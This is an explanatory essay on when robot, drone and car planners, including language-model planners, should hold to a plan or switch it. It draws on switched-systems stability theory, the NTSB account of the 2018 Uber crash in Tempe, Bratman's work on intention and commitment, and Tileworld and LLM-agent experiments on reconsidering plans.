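The predefined mode, which holds the agent to its original steps, greatly helped Gemma 4 but made little difference to Qwen3.6. All three models did better in the sequential mode, where they could revise the plan. This suggests that much of the benefit came from organising the work well, not just from following the first plan. Search worked best for two models, but a real robot can't use it in this form because it can't put a kitchen back as it was after each failed attempt.

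When the models chose the mode themselves, their success rates were 56.0 to 72.1 percent, and each model did worse than it did with its best single mode. Across the benchmarks, Oota and colleagues found no reliable sign that the models matched modes to individual tasks better than chance.

### Carrying out a bad decision faithfully

A car can be unsafe even when its motion matches its stated decision, because the statement itself may be wrong. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of statements and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5 and first judged the statements alone. They accepted a statement only if it described the scene correctly, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made logical sense. Fifty statements failed, 43 of them at least partly because the camera images did not support the description. One proposed moving left to overtake when a car was coming the other way,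 so a trajectory that matched it would have risked a head-on collision.

Of the 100 acceptable statements, 26 came with a trajectory that did not match. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched, so a mismatch is a useful warning sign. But the researchers had already removed the statements that proposed unsafe manoeuvres, so the low rate of two in 74 applies only to cars that carry out an acceptable decision. In a separate set of hazardous scenes, five of the 15 unsafe trajectories matched what the model had stated. A monitor meant to reject unsafe plans therefore has to examine the trajectory itself, even when it matches the stated decision.

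Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of the problem when they let two simple rules, one for red lights and one for imminent collisions, override Commit2Drive's decisions. In one run, the planned trajectory carried out 7,372 of the 7,375 decisions that the rules issued. Yet with the rules active, the driving score on the ten test routes fell from 53.09 to 51.57. A drop that small could be chance, but the car did not drive better even though its planned trajectory almost always followed the two safety rules.

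## Why a change of strategy can endanger a moving machine

A moving machine has to start each new plan from wherever the last one left it, so a car can carry out every decision faithfully and still crash. When software drafting an email changes its approach, it loses only the time it spent. A moving machine has momentum, has used up time and energy, and may have done something it can't undo. People nearby may also have acted on what it appeared to be doing. Any of these can make it unsafe to switch partway from one plan to another, even if each plan is safe on its own.

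### Half a swerve each way

Suppose a drone is flying at 10 metres a second towards an obstacle 35 metres ahead. To clear it, the drone must move 4 metres left or right, and it can accelerate sideways at 4 metres per second squared. In *t* seconds it moves ½ · 4 · *t*² metres sideways, so 4 metres takes about 1.4 seconds. The drone flies about 14 metres forward in that time, so whichever side the planner picks, the drone finishes the move about 21 metres before the obstacle.

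Now suppose the planner picks left and switches to right one second later. By then the drone is 2 metres left of its line and moving left at 4 metres a second. It accelerates to the right as hard as it can, but it reaches the obstacle 2.5 seconds later, when its distance to the left of the line is

2 + 4 · 2.5 − ½ · 4 · 2.5² = −0.5 metres

The minus sign means the drone is half a metre to the right of the line. It needed to be 4 metres to the right, so it hits the obstacle.

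The drone spends the first second of the reversal cancelling its leftward speed. At the end of that second it is 4 metres left of the line, with no sideways speed and 15 metres still to go, so it would pass safely if it flew straight on. Switching back to the left at that moment would also save it. The danger depends on whether the drone can still complete the new plan from its current position and speed, so the number of switches is a poor measure of it. The drone can switch from left to right and still clear the obstacle on the right only during the first 0.83 seconds after it starts to move.

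Stopping remains possible for longer. If the drone can brake at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it can abandon both sides and brake until 2.25 seconds into the approach. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, and a car with another close behind it may not be able to stop safely.

The planner's delay counts against all these limits. In the drone tests, Gemini 3.7 Flash took 3.5 seconds per step, which is as long as this whole approach lasts. That is too slow to cause the reversal or correct it, though a planner that answered every second could do both.

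The cost of changing, *C* in the test for a warranted revision, therefore depends on when the change comes. If the drone switches to the right half a second into the manoeuvre, it loses some time and energy, but if it switches at one second, it collides. A planner that chooses from a single camera image may miss the difference, because one image doesn't show how fast the drone is moving sideways.

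### Dropped plates, flat batteries and people in the way

Irreversible actions create the same problem even at low speed. A robot can move a stack of plates in one trip with both arms, or in two trips with one arm. If it starts the two-armed lift and then lets go with one arm to begin the other plan, the plates fall and break, and switching back won't repair them.

A machine can run out of energy even when every movement is reversible. Suppose a drone has three minutes of battery left and is midway between two landing pads, each two minutes away. It can reach either with a minute in reserve. If it flies towards one pad for a minute and then turns round for the other, it will be back at the midpoint a minute later with one minute of battery left, which is too little to reach either pad.

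A reversal that would otherwise be harmless can also become dangerous when someone nearby has reacted sensibly to the machine's first movement. Suppose a robot and a person approach each other in a corridor. The robot moves to its left, and the person moves to the other side to leave it room. If the robot then switches to its right, it heads toward the side the person has just moved to.

*Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (2024) supports keeping to one side, though for a different reason. Its planner compares several routes through a group of pedestrians and favours the side it chose last. The robot navigated better when it changed sides only for a significantly better route, because this kept it from reacting to noise in the measurements and predictions of the pedestrians' movements. The researchers acknowledge that their planner did not account for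 social norms, so their result doesn't show that people find a steadier robot easier to predict.

Keeping to one side can also cause a collision. *Online Motion Planning Over Multiple Homotopy Classes with Gaussian Process Inference* (2019) gives an example in which an obstacle moves towards a robot's route. (A homotopy class is a group of routes that pass the obstacles on the same sides.) A planner that could only adjust its current route, which passed to the right of the obstacle, kept bending it further into a corner until the route was no longer free of collisions. The paper's method keeps a route on each side up to date, so the robot could switch to the left partway through and avoid the obstacle. The four premises allow a switch like this, but they mean that the planner has to compare what the machine can still do, which may be less than when it set off.

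### Two stable controllers can make an unstable machine

Control engineers have a mathematical version of this argument. They call a controller stable if it brings the machine's error, the gap between its actual and intended position and speed, down to zero. Even if every controller is stable, some patterns of switching between them can make the error grow without limit. Hespanha and Morse described this as well known in their 1999 paper *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*.

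Simple arithmetic is enough to show this. Let the error have two parts, *x* and *y*, and let each controller change them once per step:

- Controller A replaces (*x*, *y*) with (2*y*, 0).
- Controller B replaces (*x*, *y*) with (0, 2*x*).

If it runs alone, each controller removes any error within two steps. Starting from (1, 0), for example, B gives (0, 2) and then (0, 0). But if the machine alternates between them, starting with B, the error goes from (1, 0) to (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8) and (16, 0), doubling at every step.

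This happens because a stable controller doesn't have to reduce the error at every step. B lets *y* grow before removing it, and A does the same with *x*. Each switch comes after the error has grown and before the controller has removed it. In the usual textbook example, which has the same structure in continuous time, two controllers each send the error inwards along a stretched spiral, one tall and narrow, the other low and wide. If the machine always switches just as the error starts moving outwards along the longer axis of the next spiral, it ends up further from its target on every turn.

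Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, give a less artificial pair of controllers, for a simulated system that drifts away from its target unless corrected. Under the first controller alone, the error eventually shrinks to about 49 percent of its previous size at each step, and under the second to about 76 percent. If the system alternates between the two at every step, the error grows by about 18 percent every two steps, or roughly fivefold in 20 steps.

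*Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, 2007) points out that a suitable pattern of switching can sometimes stabilise a system whose controllers are all unstable on their own. For some sets of stable controllers, any pattern of switching is safe. One way to prove this is to find a single measure of the error, called a common Lyapunov function, that every controller in the set always reduces. A and B have no such function, since alternating them makes the error grow.

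### How long a controller has to run

The simplest remedy is to let each controller run long enough to undo any growth it causes. The time a system stays with one controller before it switches to another is its dwell time. Suppose that under every controller the error after *t* steps satisfies

|*x*ₜ| ≤ κ · ρ^*t* · |*x*₀|

Here |*x*₀| is the size of the error at the start. The number κ, which is at least 1, allows for temporary growth, and ρ, which is below 1, sets how fast the error shrinks in the long run. If the controller runs for τ steps before the next switch, the error at that switch is at most κρ^τ times what it was at the last one. It is certain to have shrunk if

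κρ^τ < 1

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the dwell-time condition:

τ > log κ / log(1/ρ)

With κ = 4 and ρ = 0.9, the right-hand side is about 13.2, so 14 steps are enough. The error could still be 1.02 times its starting size after 13 steps, but it is at most 0.92 times that size after 14.

These are the controller's steps, not the language model's. If the controller updates 50 times a second, 14 steps last 0.28 seconds. A planner that takes several seconds to reply will satisfy the condition automatically, but a VLA that starts a new action chunk every tenth of a second could violate it. For slow planners, the greater danger is a switch that comes too late to complete, like the drone's reversal. The dwell-time condition doesn't prevent this, because it limits the error in the long run and the drone has to be in the right place 3.5 seconds from now.

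Wind and other disturbances constantly add new error, so a real machine's error never reaches exactly zero. Nakamura and colleagues prove that it still stays below a fixed limit, but this limit can be large. With their values, κ = 5.2 and ρ = 0.78, the shortest permitted dwell time is seven steps. At that dwell time, the part of the limit that comes from disturbances is 61 times a constant that reflects the strength of the disturbances. Doubling the dwell time to 14 steps reduces the multiplier to about 7. A designer who needs the machine to stay close to its path would therefore want to wait much longer than the minimum between switches.

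The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It assumes the worst about every switch, and many machines that switch faster are perfectly stable. Hespanha and Morse proved that switching only has to be slow on average. In their version, the number of switches *N* in any period of length *T* must satisfy

*N* ≤ *N*₀ + *T*/τ

where τ is now an average dwell time and *N*₀ allows for short bursts. With *N*₀ = 2 and an average of 10 seconds, a machine may switch up to five times in any 30 seconds, and some of those switches can come in quick succession. It could then respond at once to a sudden danger, as long as it switched less often afterwards.

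A fixed waiting time can also be dangerous. Hespanha and Morse warn that in some nonlinear systems, an unsuitable controller can make the error grow to infinity before the wait is over. Designers of such systems have therefore mostly preferred hysteresis, which switches only when a new option is better by a margin and sets no minimum waiting time.

### An algorithm that switches less

Nakamura and colleagues combine the dwell-time condition with a method for choosing the best controller while the system runs. At every step, their algorithm calculates what each controller would have cost so far if it had been in charge from the start. The cost might combine distance from the target with the effort used. The algorithm then gives controller *i* the probability

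*p*ᵢ ∝ exp(−η · total cost of *i*)

where η sets how strongly past costs affect the choice. A new random draw at every step would cause constant switching, for the same reason that a language model with no memory of its strategy switches by chance. The algorithm therefore uses "lazy sampling", which keeps the current choice unless its probability has fallen. Suppose there are two controllers and their probabilities move from 50 and 50 percent to 48 and 52. Independent draws would produce a switch half the time. Lazy sampling produces one only 2 percent of the time, yet over many runs it still selects each controller with the right probability.

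Rare switches can still come close together, so a filter enforces the dwell time. After each switch, it ignores new choices for τ steps and then adopts the current choice.

In the long run, the algorithm's average cost per step is no higher than that of the best single controller, which nobody could have identified in advance. In an ordinary simulation with four controllers, versions without lazy sampling or without the filter did about as well as the full method. In a second simulation, the researchers designed the costs to provoke rapid switching between the two controllers that are unstable in alternation. Without the filter, errors and costs were much larger. A test that doesn't provoke such switching could therefore make the filter look unnecessary.

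The proof that the error stays limited is the most useful part for language-model planners, because it holds for any sequence of choices that enters the filter. The limit would still apply if a language model made the choices, even at random. But the model could only choose from a fixed list of controllers that engineers had already tested, and the guarantee of low cost would no longer hold.

### What a language model does to the assumptions

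Without an arrangement like that, a language-model planner undermines most of the assumptions behind the dwell-time condition. The control theorist Liberzon summarizes the standard results as requiring each control mode to be stable and switching to be slow enough. A language model that writes new code or picks new speeds during a task can create a mode that nobody has tested, so its κ and ρ, and therefore the required wait, are unknown.

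Software can sometimes estimate the wait. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) does this for systems whose dynamics are unknown at first, and bounds the estimate's error. But it deals with linear systems and a set of defined modes, a much narrower problem than a robot following improvised instructions.

The condition also assumes that the error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion over time. Tanwani (2022), in *ISS of Switched Systems under Dwell-Time Conditions*, gives a counterexample that breaks this assumption, because the error shrinks more and more slowly as the system approaches its target. Each controller would eventually reach the target on its own, but when the system switches between them, the error can settle into a repeating loop, however long the minimum wait between switches.

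A change of strategy usually also breaks the assumption that all the controllers have the same target. A drone that passes an obstacle on the left is aiming for a different place from one that passes on the right. Veer and Poulakakis (2018), in *Ultimate Boundedness for Switched Systems with Multiple Equilibria Under Disturbances*, studied this case, partly with walking robots in mind. They proved that if the switching is slow enough on average, the machine eventually stays within a limited region that contains all the targets. The region doesn't shrink to a point even without disturbances.

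A walking robot that changes gait may only need to stay within a safe range of movements, which is a much weaker guarantee than avoiding a collision. But a drone that keeps switching between a target on the left of an obstacle and one on the right has to cross the space where the obstacle is. Switching slowly will keep the drone from flying off, but it won't keep it from hitting the obstacle.

The algorithm by Nakamura and colleagues guarantees good performance only if disturbances don't depend on which controller is running. This assumption lets it replay the disturbances to calculate what another controller would have done. The assumption holds for wind, but people break it because they react to the robot. A pedestrian who steps aside because the robot moved left would have done something else if it had moved right.

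Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, try to fit the language model itself into the theory. They treat it as a slow supervisor that adjusts the settings of a fast controller. A late reply acts as a delay, and after a failed call the old settings stay in force. They write the settings that the model chooses as

θ = θ* + δ

where θ* is the ideal choice and δ is the model's error. If large errors are rare and a small error in the settings causes only a small change in the motion, a controller that tolerates disturbances should stay within limits. Du and Chan present this as a template for designing systems and say that it is not a theorem. They call the general lack of formal stability proofs the central open problem in the field.

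The template suits numerical settings better than choices between strategies. If a model sets a drone's speed to 2.1 metres a second when 2.0 would be ideal, the motion changes only slightly. But choosing right when the drone is already committed to the left can't be a small error, because there is no safe value halfway between the two. Du and Chan allow the settings to include a choice of mode, but their argument that a small error leads to a small change in motion doesn't cover a jump from one strategy to another.

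### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its automated driving software contained no language model. The crash is relevant because the software kept changing its classification of the woman and discarded evidence each time. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the sequence:

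| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
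| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and past positions. Whenever it reclassified the object, it discarded those positions. Radar and lidar (a laser scanner) had followed the woman for more than four seconds as she crossed, but the software never kept one label for her long enough to predict that she would walk into the car's lane. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

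The changing labels delayed the car's response but did not make it swerve back and forth. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and built it up gradually. Within those limits, a car at about 45 miles (72 kilometres) an hour needs roughly 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking a little over two seconds before the impact. The software still predicted, 2.5 seconds before the impact, that a bicycle would travel along the next lane. At 1.5 seconds it produced a plan to steer round the object on the right, but 0.3 seconds later that plan was no longer possible.

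The system had already discarded its evidence too readily, and a rule against overreacting then kept it on course for too long. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, Uber had programmed the software to hold back for one second after it detected an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. By then, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. The software was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car was travelling at 39 miles (63 kilometres) an hour when it hit her.

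Other failures also contributed to the collision. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, including poor oversight of its operators, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The pedestrian was crossing outside a crosswalk, and drugs may have impaired her judgement. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. In simulations by Volvo, the manufacturer, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

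After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time to avoid her. Because Uber made several changes together, the simulation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping past positions.

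## How firmly a machine should hold to its plan

The software in the Tempe crash discarded evidence too readily, then held its course for one second after detecting an emergency. Correcting one fault can make the other worse, because a rule that makes a plan harder to replace by mistake also makes it harder to replace for a good reason. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued about this balance since the 1980s.

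### Why limited reasoners settle questions in advance

The philosopher Michael Bratman made the best-known case for commitment in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He treats intentions as parts of plans that a person has already adopted, and these plans shape the person's later reasoning. They also help people organise their actions over time and coordinate with one another.

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) applied the idea to artificial agents. Weighing options takes time, and the world may change meanwhile and invalidate the result. A plan reduces the work because it narrows what the agent has to consider. Someone who plans to attend a meeting only has to work out how to get there. She can ignore options that clash with the meeting and take it as given when she plans the rest of her day. She loses these benefits if she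 reconsiders whether to go every few minutes, so she should be reluctant to reconsider her plans.

Coordination is a second reason for a machine to keep to its plan, and it would apply even if the machine could reason very quickly. A colleague can set off for the lawn to collect a parcel only if the drone is likely to keep to its plan to land there.

Bratman and colleagues propose a design in which a filter blocks any option that is incompatible with the current plan, so the agent spends no time weighing it. A second mechanism, the override, lists events important enough to reopen the plan. For a drone heading to a lawn, the filter would block the roof as a landing site, but a person on the lawn would trigger the override. The agent would then compare the two sites, and might still choose the lawn.

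They call an agent cautious when a conflicting option makes it reconsider and bold when it carries on regardless. Either can be a mistake, as they show with an imaginary repair robot that has brought a new picture tube to fix a computer screen:

| What the robot finds | What it does | What weighing the options shows, or would have shown | Right choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned down | Reconsiders | Turning it up is far cheaper | Yes |
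| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders | Repair is slightly better, but the weighing cost more than it gained | No |
| The old tube is repairable but near the end of its life | Reconsiders | The original plan is best | No |
| A different spare tube, which is worse | Carries on | The original plan is best | Yes |
| A different spare tube, which is slightly better | Carries on | A quick comparison would have paid off | No |
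| The same, but the robot has urgent work waiting | Carries on | The comparison would have cost more than it gained | Yes |

No override can avoid all three mistakes. An override that triggered only when reconsidering was worthwhile would need the result in advance, and the agent could then switch without reconsidering. Designers can only choose which mistakes to make rarer. Bratman and colleagues suggest reconsidering readily when an alternative could save an expensive part, and not reconsidering when two parts are nearly the same. By the same reasoning, a drone should reconsider its plan for any new obstacle but not for a route two metres shorter.

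Bratman later emphasised, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, that people often stick to an intention out of habit, without deciding to. He defends such habits on the grounds that they have good results overall. This defence invites an objection that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised against moral rules, that it is "rule-worship" to follow a generally useful rule when breaking it would clearly be better. Bratman restricts his theory to try to avoid this objection. It applies even more strongly to a commit window, because a timer, unlike a person, can't detect that keeping to the plan is about to cause an accident.

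### When an agent may drop a goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, made the idea precise by specifying when an agent can drop a goal. Suppose an agent adopted goal *g* for reason *r*, and let *B*(…) mean that the agent believes the statement in brackets. It keeps the goal until one of these holds:

- *B*(*g* is achieved)
- *B*(*g* is impossible)
- *B*(*r* no longer holds)

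*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) describes a stricter version, "fanatical" commitment, which ends only under the first two conditions. If the customer cancels the order, a fanatically committed drone will still try to deliver the parcel, because delivery is possible and hasn't happened yet.

These rules keep a machine committed to its goal but let it change how it pursues that goal. A person committed to reaching the airport by six will try a second taxi, then a rental car. A drone can likewise switch from delivering a parcel on the lawn to delivering it on the roof and remain fully committed to the delivery, so commitment to a goal does not prevent a machine from switching back and forth between strategies.

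A designer could treat the strategy as a goal too, for example "pass the tree on the left", with the reason that the left is the better side. But if the two sides score almost equally, noise in the camera image can reverse their order and remove the reason for the goal. The third condition will then allow a switch at every call unless the reason includes a margin, such as "the right is not better by more than 5 points".

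All three conditions also depend on what the agent believes. A robot can push against a locked door indefinitely without violating any of them if its software never registers that the door is locked.

### How often to reconsider

Pollack and Ringuette (1990) built a simulated robot and an unpredictable simulated world, both adjustable, to study such questions by experiment. In *Introducing the Tileworld*, they hypothesized that the best way to control an agent's reasoning depends largely on its environment.

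Kinny and Georgeff tested how firmly an agent should hold to its plan in 1991, using a simplified Tileworld, a grid in which opportunities to score appear and vanish. Their bold agents finished each plan before reconsidering, while cautious ones reconsidered whenever they could. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time rechecking plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly, because they dropped hopeless plans sooner.

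A simple model shows how the rate of change and the cost of planning combine. Suppose a machine reconsiders its plan every *k* seconds and loses *p* seconds of progress each time. Events that ruin the plan happen λ times a second on average, and the machine follows a ruined plan for about *k*/2 seconds before it next checks. The share of time it loses is roughly

*L* = *p*/*k* + λ*k*/2

which is smallest when

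*k* = √(2*p*/λ)

If planning takes two seconds and something ruins the plan every 100 seconds, the machine should reconsider every 20 seconds. It then loses about 20 percent of its time, half to planning and half to following ruined plans. If something ruins the plan every 25 seconds instead, the best interval drops to 10 seconds. With a planner a hundred times faster, the machine should reconsider ten times as often, or every two seconds in the first example.

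The model includes lost time but not collisions. A car can't keep following its plan for several seconds after a child steps into the road, so immediate dangers need a separate trigger for changing the plan.

A fixed interval also wastes effort when the machine could tell that nothing relevant has changed. Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, let the agent decide at each step whether to deliberate. They adapted a method by Russell and Wefald that treats deliberation as one more possible action, with an estimated value:

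value of deliberating = expected improvement in the next action − cost of the time spent

The agent can either deliberate or carry out the next step of its current plan. It deliberates if it estimates that doing so has the higher value. In the Tileworld, agents that used this method outperformed agents with fixed policies.

However, the agent can only make these estimates if it knows how its environment tends to change. Schut and Wooldridge assumed that it knew the relevant probabilities and that they stayed constant, and they acknowledge that this is a demanding assumption. A drone in an unfamiliar building does not know these probabilities. Its software could ask a language model to estimate them, but that would require another slow and uncertain call just to decide whether a call is worthwhile.

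### A robot that monitored its own plan

A robot's plan can also fail partway through, well before the next scheduled check. Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues (2000), in *Intention reconsideration in theory and practice*, addressed this with a simulated robot called Milou, which had to collect potato crisps from two factory rooms and take them to a laboratory. They note that if Milou planned to go through a door that was closed, and nothing detected that the plan had failed, it would circle outside the door forever.

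Two programs controlled Milou. A deliberator, which ran every two seconds, chose the next destination. A navigation program, which ran ten times a second, found a route and steered. It continually sent the deliberator two numbers between 0 and 1. *Satisfaction* measured how fully Milou had achieved the current goal, and *adequacy* measured how achievable the goal still looked.

Adequacy combined how good the route was according to the map, whether the route's requirements were met at that moment, and how much the robot's current behaviours conflicted. A long, cluttered corridor lowered the first value, and a closed door on the route reduced the second to zero.

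Milou set off for room A, which was closer. After about 20 seconds its sonar detected that the main door was closed, and adequacy fell to 0. The navigation program found a second route through a cluttered corridor, but adequacy rose only to 0.2. About ten seconds after the first drop, the deliberator sent Milou to room B instead, since it had to go there anyway.

When Milou returned to room A, the door was still closed and adequacy fell sharply again. This time there was nothing else useful to do first, so the deliberator kept the goal and Milou took the corridor. A low score prompted the deliberator to compare the alternatives, and its decision depended on what they were. A rule that dropped every goal scoring below 0.3 would have made Milou give up on room A.

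The navigation program did not store closed doors permanently, so Milou tried the main door of room A a second time and had to take a detour. On the way out to the laboratory, it tried the door again, and somebody had opened it. A robot that permanently records a door as closed may avoid a good route long after the door has opened, so designers also have to decide how long a reason for abandoning a plan should last.

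The test was a single simulated run with moderate sensor noise, which the researchers offered as an illustration. Its most useful feature for today's planners is the division of work. A faster program with direct access to the sonar reported that the route had failed, so the deliberator did not have to infer it.

### The case for choosing afresh

Bratman and colleagues concede that an agent with unlimited computing power could perhaps work out the best action at every instant. Opponents of commitment can therefore argue that if planning were fast and reliable and used no resources, a machine that chose again at every moment would lose little, and would often look just as steady as one committed to a plan.

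An accurate planner keeps to its plan whenever that is worthwhile, without a rule forcing it to, because progress makes the current plan more attractive. Suppose a drone starts midway between two landing pads, each two minutes away. After it has flown north for a minute, the north pad is one minute away and the south pad three, so the planner will choose north again if it compares them afresh. It can also consider the time and energy needed to turn round, the risk of a half-finished swerve and the inconvenience to a waiting colleague.

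If a fresh choice is always the best one available, a commitment rule has no effect when the plan matches that choice and makes the machine do something worse when it doesn't. In the worst case, the machine detects a hazard and drives into it because it is committed to its plan for another eight seconds. Designers can add exceptions for hazards, but they have to think of each kind in advance, which isn't necessary if the machine chooses afresh.

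I​t is a strong argument, but it depends on each of its premises.

Planners are getting faster, but many are still too slow to make a new choice at every moment. In the drone tests, the model that did best with stationary targets needed 3.5 seconds per step, so a drone using it keeps to each decision for several seconds even without a commitment rule.

Calls to a model take time, energy and usually money. The square-root formula suggests that machines should reconsider their plans more often as these demands fall, which supports those who argue against commitment. As *p* approaches zero, so does the best interval between checks.

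**Reliability.** Even free planning is harmful if it can produce an unwarranted switch. Suppose each reconsideration has a probability *q* of causing one, and undoing the damage takes *C* seconds. The cost of reconsidering is then *p* + *qC*, and the best interval becomes

*k* = √(2(*p* + *qC*)/λ)

With *p* = 0, *q* = 0.1, *C* = 5 seconds and one real failure every 100 seconds, the machine should still wait 10 seconds between checks.

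When the planner is unreliable, a commitment rule can also help by overriding its fresh choice. Suppose there is a good reason to switch at 2 percent of calls, and the planner switches at 90 percent of those. At the other calls, it switches by mistake 10 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 calls, it makes 18 warranted switches and 98 unwarranted ones. A rule that blocked every switch would be right about five out of every six times it blocked one. But the 18 warranted switches may include the ones that prevent a collision, so the rule could be unsafe even though most of its refusals are correct.

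When a machine considers changing its plan, it can account for a colleague's wasted trip only if it has information that the colleague has set off. People often rely on a machine's plan without telling it. Keeping to the plan protects them anyway, so Bratman's argument from coordination still holds even if planning becomes very fast.

### Calls saved and moves wasted

Huang and colleagues give figures for the trade-off between the effort of planning and the consequences of being wrong. They studied how heavily a plan relies on assumptions, not how long an agent keeps to it, but their results show what a designer gains and loses by letting a model plan far ahead.

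They gave three language models 100 text-based problems that involved searching a building for a coin. DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B also got 100 problems that involved moving household objects between rooms, while Gemini-3-Flash got only ten of these because of the cost. When the connections between rooms were hidden, the models that planned directly in words solved at least 99 percent of the coin problems with either approach. These are the averages per problem:

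| How the model planned | Failed attempts | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Used only observed connections | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Guessed the rest | 2.80 | 3.8 |
| Guessed the rest, with accurate statistics | 1.53 | 2.5 |
| Started by guessing, stopped after some failures, with accurate statistics | 1.05 | 2.9 |

With good statistics, guessing saved about 1.8 calls per problem and added about 1.5 failed attempts. It therefore saved time only if a failed attempt took less than about 1.2 times as long as a call. Without statistics, a failed attempt had to take less than about 0.2 times as long as a call. In the simulator, a rejected move left the agent where it was. But a real robot that guesses wrong has to travel to the closed door and back, which will usually take longer than a call of a few seconds.

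The household tasks gave a similar result when the models planned in words. DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B made about a third fewer calls when they guessed, but had more failed attempts. When the models instead had to write a formal description of the household for a conventional planner, the cautious versions, which relied only on observed facts, had slightly or clearly more failed attempts, depending on the model. Caution evidently doesn't help much if the model can't write the facts down correctly.

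The comparison also doesn't show how much of the reduction in calls came from having the statistics and how much from planning far ahead, because the cautious planners never received the statistics. Huang and colleagues calculated the statistics from the test problems, so the figures were exactly right. The models treated them almost as facts, but nobody tested what would happen if they were wrong.

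### When the planner doesn't take in what it sees

The argument for fresh choice depends on the planner using the latest observation, and two results from Huang and colleagues suggest that planners don't always do so. When Gemini-3-Flash wrote formal descriptions and had the statistics, it contradicted known facts more often, 0.79 times per problem instead of 0.47. It sometimes listed a likely connection that it had already found to be missing. When DeepSeek-Flash used the cautious method, nearly all its failures came from recording the agent in the wrong room, typically because it had copied the starting position without updating it.

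In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of error. In one example, a text-based household agent is told that there is a knife on the table, then reasons that it still needs to find a knife and searches elsewhere. They report that such neglect was common in failed runs, whether or not the agent had special training.

To trace the cause, they collected 100 cases from two trained agents and measured what each agent "believed" at three moments. They added a yes-or-no question about the relevant fact, such as whether a key was in a box, to the agent's history and compared the scores the model gave to "yes" and "no". To remove any built-in preference for one answer, they subtracted the difference between the two scores when the model saw the question without the history. A positive result meant a correct belief and a negative result a false one.

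Before acting, the agents had no firm view, and their scores were close to zero. After acting but before seeing the result, they had a strong, false expectation, and their scores were negative. Seeing the result raised the scores only slightly and left them negative, which Wang and colleagues call belief inertia. When the researchers added a correct description of the situation to the agents' input, the agents' beliefs became correct and they completed more tasks, so they could often act correctly once they had the right belief.

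A planner with belief inertia can keep repeating a useless action even without a commitment rule, because it makes a new choice at every step from the same false belief. Reconsidering more often won't help. A commitment rule has the same weakness if it lets the planner decide when a goal has become impossible.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, makes the agent write down three things before it acts: what it expected its last action to do, whether the observation matches, and a revised summary of the situation. The summary replaces the full history in the next call. They tested it on three sets of simulated household and science tasks:

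| Agent and task set (unfamiliar tasks) | Without the remedy | With it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, instructions only, ALFWorld | 47.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement, ALFWorld | 70.8% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement, ScienceWorld | 52.8% | 70.8% |

The first two rows cover household tasks, and the third covers science tasks. Across all the tests, agents trained to use the method improved by an average of 10.4 percentage points, while those that were only told to use it improved by 3.3. The trained agents were small models, so the 10.4-point gain may not apply to the much larger models that now direct robots.

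In a test with Qwen2.5-3B, the remedy reduced the average number of tokens per task from 1,213 to 893, because the summary was shorter than the history, and the number of turns from 20.4 to 18.2. Extra reasoning alone does not explain the gain. When DeepSeek V3.2 instead reflected several times on its situation, it used more reasoning tokens but succeeded in 46.3 percent of tasks, compared with 49.8 percent with the remedy.

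Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to surprise, meaning that an agent that has stated a prediction can detect when the prediction was wrong. But in their equations, the model's input already includes the new observation when it writes its "prediction", so the model could adjust the prediction to fit. A stricter version would store the prediction before the robot moves. For a drone, software could then check some predictions, such as "I will be two metres further left", against sensor readings without asking the model whether they match.

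### Who detects that a plan has failed

If failures could be detected reliably, the two sides would build machines that behave almost identically. A committed machine would drop its plan as soon as a failure was detected, and a machine that kept reconsidering its plan would have no reason to switch before then. The machines behave differently when detection is poor, and the better design depends on who or what detects the failure and how reliably.

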